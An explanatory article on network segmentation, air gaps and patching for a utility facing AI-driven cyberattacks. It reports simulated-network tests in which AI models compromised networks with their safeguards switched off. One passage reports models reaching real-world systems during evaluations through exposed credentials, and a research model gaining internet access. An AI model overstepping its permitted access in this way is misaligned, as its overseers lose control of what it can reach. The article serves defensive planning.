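The way malware crosses air gaps has hardly changed. In 2021, the security company ESET examined 17 sets of malware built to reach air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives. A plant that brings in model updates on removable media therefore adds another transfer of the kind attackers already exploit. If it does so once a quarter, with signed files and one dedicated USB drive, it has much less to check than a plant where contractors plug in whatever they bring.

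### Why the statistics are weak

Companies that segment their networks tend to do other things well too. Suppose 80% of them have strong security teams, compared with 20% of companies that don't segment. Each year intruders reach the core systems of 2% of companies with strong teams and 10% of those with weak teams, and segmentation makes no difference at all. The yearly rates are then

segmented: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

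not segmented: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

In a survey of these companies, segmentation would appear to more than halve the risk, although in this example it has no effect. Bias can also make segmentation look less effective than it is, because banks and power companies segment more than most companies and attract more skilled attackers.

Incident records can also miss cases where separation worked. If a boundary stops an intruder on an office laptop, the company may reinstall the laptop and never report the incident, while an intruder who reaches the plant makes the news. Surveys rely on companies' own descriptions of their networks. A company that reports segmentation may have separate switches and cables, or it may have a few VLANs with many forgotten exceptions.

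Insurers have better data than most, because they can compare what clients say about their security with the insurance claims those clients later file. The broker Marsh McLennan did this in 2023 and found that system hardening, such as switching off unneeded services, had the strongest link with fewer incidents. This is a correlation, and it doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation.

A large operator that has to separate 40 sites over several years could get better evidence by choosing the order at random and having the same testers attack both the separated sites and those still waiting. The comparison would show only how well separation stops those testers, but that is more than a survey can show.

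The case for the strictest barriers doesn't depend on statistics. If no cable, radio link or shared machine connects a pressure switch to anything else, a remote attacker can't send it a command. The uncertainty is whether the plant is really built that way.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

Tests on simulated networks avoid some of these problems because every attacker faces the same target. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

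The network, called Zero Energy, imitates the office IT of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
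|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but the difference hardly matters to a defender when an attacker can afford to retry at this price.

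The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the released versions.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began with a foothold.

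The effects of other conditions are harder to judge. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. They also had no internet access, so they couldn't download tools.

The setup error matters most for the question of separation, because it means the test provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. The test provides more evidence about lateral movement, which internal boundaries are supposed to prevent, and zero trust already assumes that an intruder has a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

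Disabled safeguards are less reassuring than they seem. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that on an older AISI network, freely downloadable models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds for harder networks, attackers could run a model this strong by mid-2027 on hardware where no provider can refuse their requests.

The security company Irregular also tested the older of the two Astra models and reached a milder conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds that the model could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but averaged only 52% on evasion tasks, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This is a good argument for human monitoring, since the model is excellent at getting through a network but mediocre at hiding.

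#### Simulated industrial networks

Zero Energy contains no industrial plant, so it offers no direct evidence about pumps or turbines. AISI's separate industrial simulation, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on a control system, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

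A month later, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview had since become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April.

A simulated attack on a control system is still far from lasting damage, because a real intruder would have to understand a particular plant, get past its safety equipment and avoid the operators. Dragos said after the Monterrey intrusion that attackers could not yet carry out industrial attacks with AI acting on its own. But operators buy plant equipment to last twenty years, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling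 every 4.7 months. An operator who relies on an attack being difficult has to keep checking that it still is.

#### Which barriers the result challenges

| Barrier | What the Zero Energy result means for it |
|---|---|
| VLANs, firewall rules and permissions | Weaker than before, since a model may find a flaw or wrong setting that experts missed |
| Passwords and keys stored on servers | Weaker, because an intruder inside the network can search for them cheaply |
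| A security team that watches and responds | Not tested |
| Data diode | The one-way hardware is unaffected, but the software on either side could have flaws |
| No physical link | Unaffected, as long as no forgotten link exists |
| Pressure switch wired to the pump's motor | Unaffected |

The table supports ASD's view that software settings alone shouldn't protect vital systems. Those settings are still useful because they can slow an intruder down, and each failed attempt to get past them is a chance to raise an alarm. But experts reviewed Zero Energy too, so the utility should no longer assume that a boundary is safe because an expert reviewed it.

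Forgotten physical links matter most, because an AI agent can find in a few minutes a maintenance modem that no human attacker would have bothered to look for. The utility can use the same persistence by having a model search its network diagrams, cable records and router settings for paths that shouldn't exist.

Models have also crossed boundaries that their own developers set. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October and moved such training to systems without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*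 (2026). These cases are a warning about test environments in particular, where people tend to leave working passwords because nothing there is supposed to be real.

### Cutting off an intruder that doesn't sleep

Attackers now use AI agents in real intrusions. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) said that the agency had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. These frameworks, such as ARTEX and HexStrike, use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. They let attackers work faster, hit more organisations and try more routes into each one, but CISA stresses that they don't change the methods attackers use or the flaws they target.

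British officials describe the same pattern. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold API access. The trade in stolen endpoints therefore helps make attacks on other targets cheaper.

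CISA's urgent actions include dividing networks with physical or logical boundaries. CISA also tells organisations to name the people who may carry out containment actions, and to approve and test those actions in advance. The alert sets no deadline, but the times from AISI's Zero Energy test suggest that approval can't wait for the incident. Suppose the utility's monitoring raises an alarm at 10 p.m. and the engineer on call has to wait until 9 a.m. for a manager's permission to disconnect the gateway. That 11-hour delay is more than twice as long as the fastest run in the test.

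A rough calculation shows how much a response is worth. Suppose each attempt to cross a boundary costs the attacker $168 and succeeds 5% of the time. With $10,000 the attacker can make 59 attempts, and if nobody responds, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

Now let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited money, the attacker gets through with a probability of only

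s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

If a boundary stops 95% of attempts and defenders catch one failed attempt in ten, an attacker who keeps trying has a 34% chance of getting through before being caught. If defenders catch half of the failed attempts, the chance falls below 10%. The formula treats attempts as independent, but a model learns from its failures, and one hidden flaw may defeat the defence every time. Still, it shows that such a boundary gives little protection against an attacker that can retry indefinitely at low cost, unless someone responds to the failed attempts.

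To catch more intrusions, CISA advises looking for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that doesn't fit a system's normal work. Unusual outgoing traffic is easier to spot on an inference server than on an ordinary office computer, because the server has few legitimate reasons to initiate connections.

If the utility removes an intruder but leaves a stolen password valid or a hidden account in place, the next attacker may start from there. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in a target system.

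### The case against strict separation

#### Defenders need AI too

Attackers are using AI to compromise industrial devices faster than traditional defences can keep up, according to *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including a group on enabling AI defences in OT environments. The coalition also wants stronger basic security and more resilience, so it isn't asking operators to remove their boundaries. But a rule that keeps all AI out of the plant would also keep out the monitoring it recommends.

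Some coalition members sell industrial security products and would gain from this advice, but the argument has independent support. Over two weeks in late 2026, AISI had several models search a copy of its research platform for misconfigurations. The models helped staff find and fix several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users.

AISI's exercise also suggests how to answer the objection, because the models worked on a staging version rather than the live system. The utility can similarly send copies of logs, network traffic and firewall settings out through a diode and have an outside AI system search them for signs of an intruder. The exported logs and settings would also help an attacker, so the server that analyses them becomes a high-value asset.

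The case for separation is weaker when defenders want AI to act as well as monitor. If a model outside the plant detects an intruder at 3 a.m., a person has to be woken to respond. One compromise is to let the AI cut certain connections but not restore them. For example, it could close the historian's link to the office, because the plant has practised running without that link. An attacker who fooled the AI could then cause an inconvenience but couldn't open a route into the plant. The utility should not extend this permission to any connection the plant needs to deliver water, since a false alarm would then interrupt the supply.

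This complaint is strongest when it comes from small utilities. A utility with no security staff can't monitor exported logs, and an outside service with access to its network may well protect it better than a boundary nobody maintains. The utility should still insist that it can switch off the service's connection itself and that the connection doesn't reach the controllers.

#### People work around barriers

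Some planners will turn to unapproved tools when the approved assistant is too slow or too limited, so a strict design can leak more data than a looser one that people use. The utility should anticipate how busy planners will work around a control, and give them an approved way to do the task before blocking the unapproved one.

This is an argument for better tools inside the office zone. It is much weaker at the plant boundary, because a planner who wants to summarise a contract doesn't need to reach a pump controller. Engineers sometimes do, and a contractor who finds the jump host inconvenient may install a modem to bypass it. Regular scans for unknown devices help more here than adding to the security policy.

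#### Separated systems miss patches

By mid-November 2026, vulnerability databases had listed more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which means about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from fewer than 700 in 2025.

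A disconnected server goes unpatched until staff carry the fixes in, and its known weaknesses accumulate in the meantime. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says the danger comes from "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*), and many plants have such vulnerabilities.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

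But hurried patching also breaks things. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Officials linked only that outage to patching, so the week doesn't prove a trend, but the NSA's case shows that even an organisation with some of the best security engineers in the world can take down its own systems by patching in a hurry.

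### Patch now or test first?

The right delay depends on how exposed a system is. Let h be the daily chance that someone exploits the flaw while it is unpatched, t the number of days spent testing the update, and B the loss from a breach. Let testing cut the chance of a harmful update from f₀ to f₁, and let O be the loss from the outage that such an update would cause. Testing first is worthwhile if

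h × t × B < (f₀ − f₁) × O

Suppose a week of testing reduces the chance of a harmful update from 2% to 0.5%. With invented but plausible figures for two of the utility's systems, the comparison looks like this:

| | Internet-facing gateway | Separated plant server |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of exploitation | 1% | 0.001% |
| Loss from a breach | $1 million | $10 million |
| Loss from an outage | $200,000 | $2 million |
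| Expected loss from waiting a week | $70,000 | $700 |
| Expected loss that testing avoids | $3,000 | $30,000 |

The utility should patch the gateway at once, even though an update will occasionally break it. It should test patches before installing them on the plant server, even though a breach there would cost ten times as much. Separation makes a server harder to patch, but it also gives staff time to test the patch first.

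At these figures, the expected loss from leaving the plant server unpatched reaches $30,000 after 300 days. If the number of dangerous flaws found each year doubles, h doubles too, and the loss reaches that amount after only 150 days. A utility that has always updated its plant during the annual shutdown may therefore need a second maintenance window. If the server has a forgotten link to the office, h could be hundreds of times higher, and the calculation for the gateway would apply instead.

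Separate zones can also limit the damage from a bad update, provided the utility doesn't install it everywhere at once. It could start with the public chatbot, whose failure would matter least, move on to the document assistant a day later, and bring the update into the plant only after both have run without trouble for a week. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the utility needs to move faster. It can close the affected connection first, which takes minutes if staff have practised, and test the patch while the connection is down.
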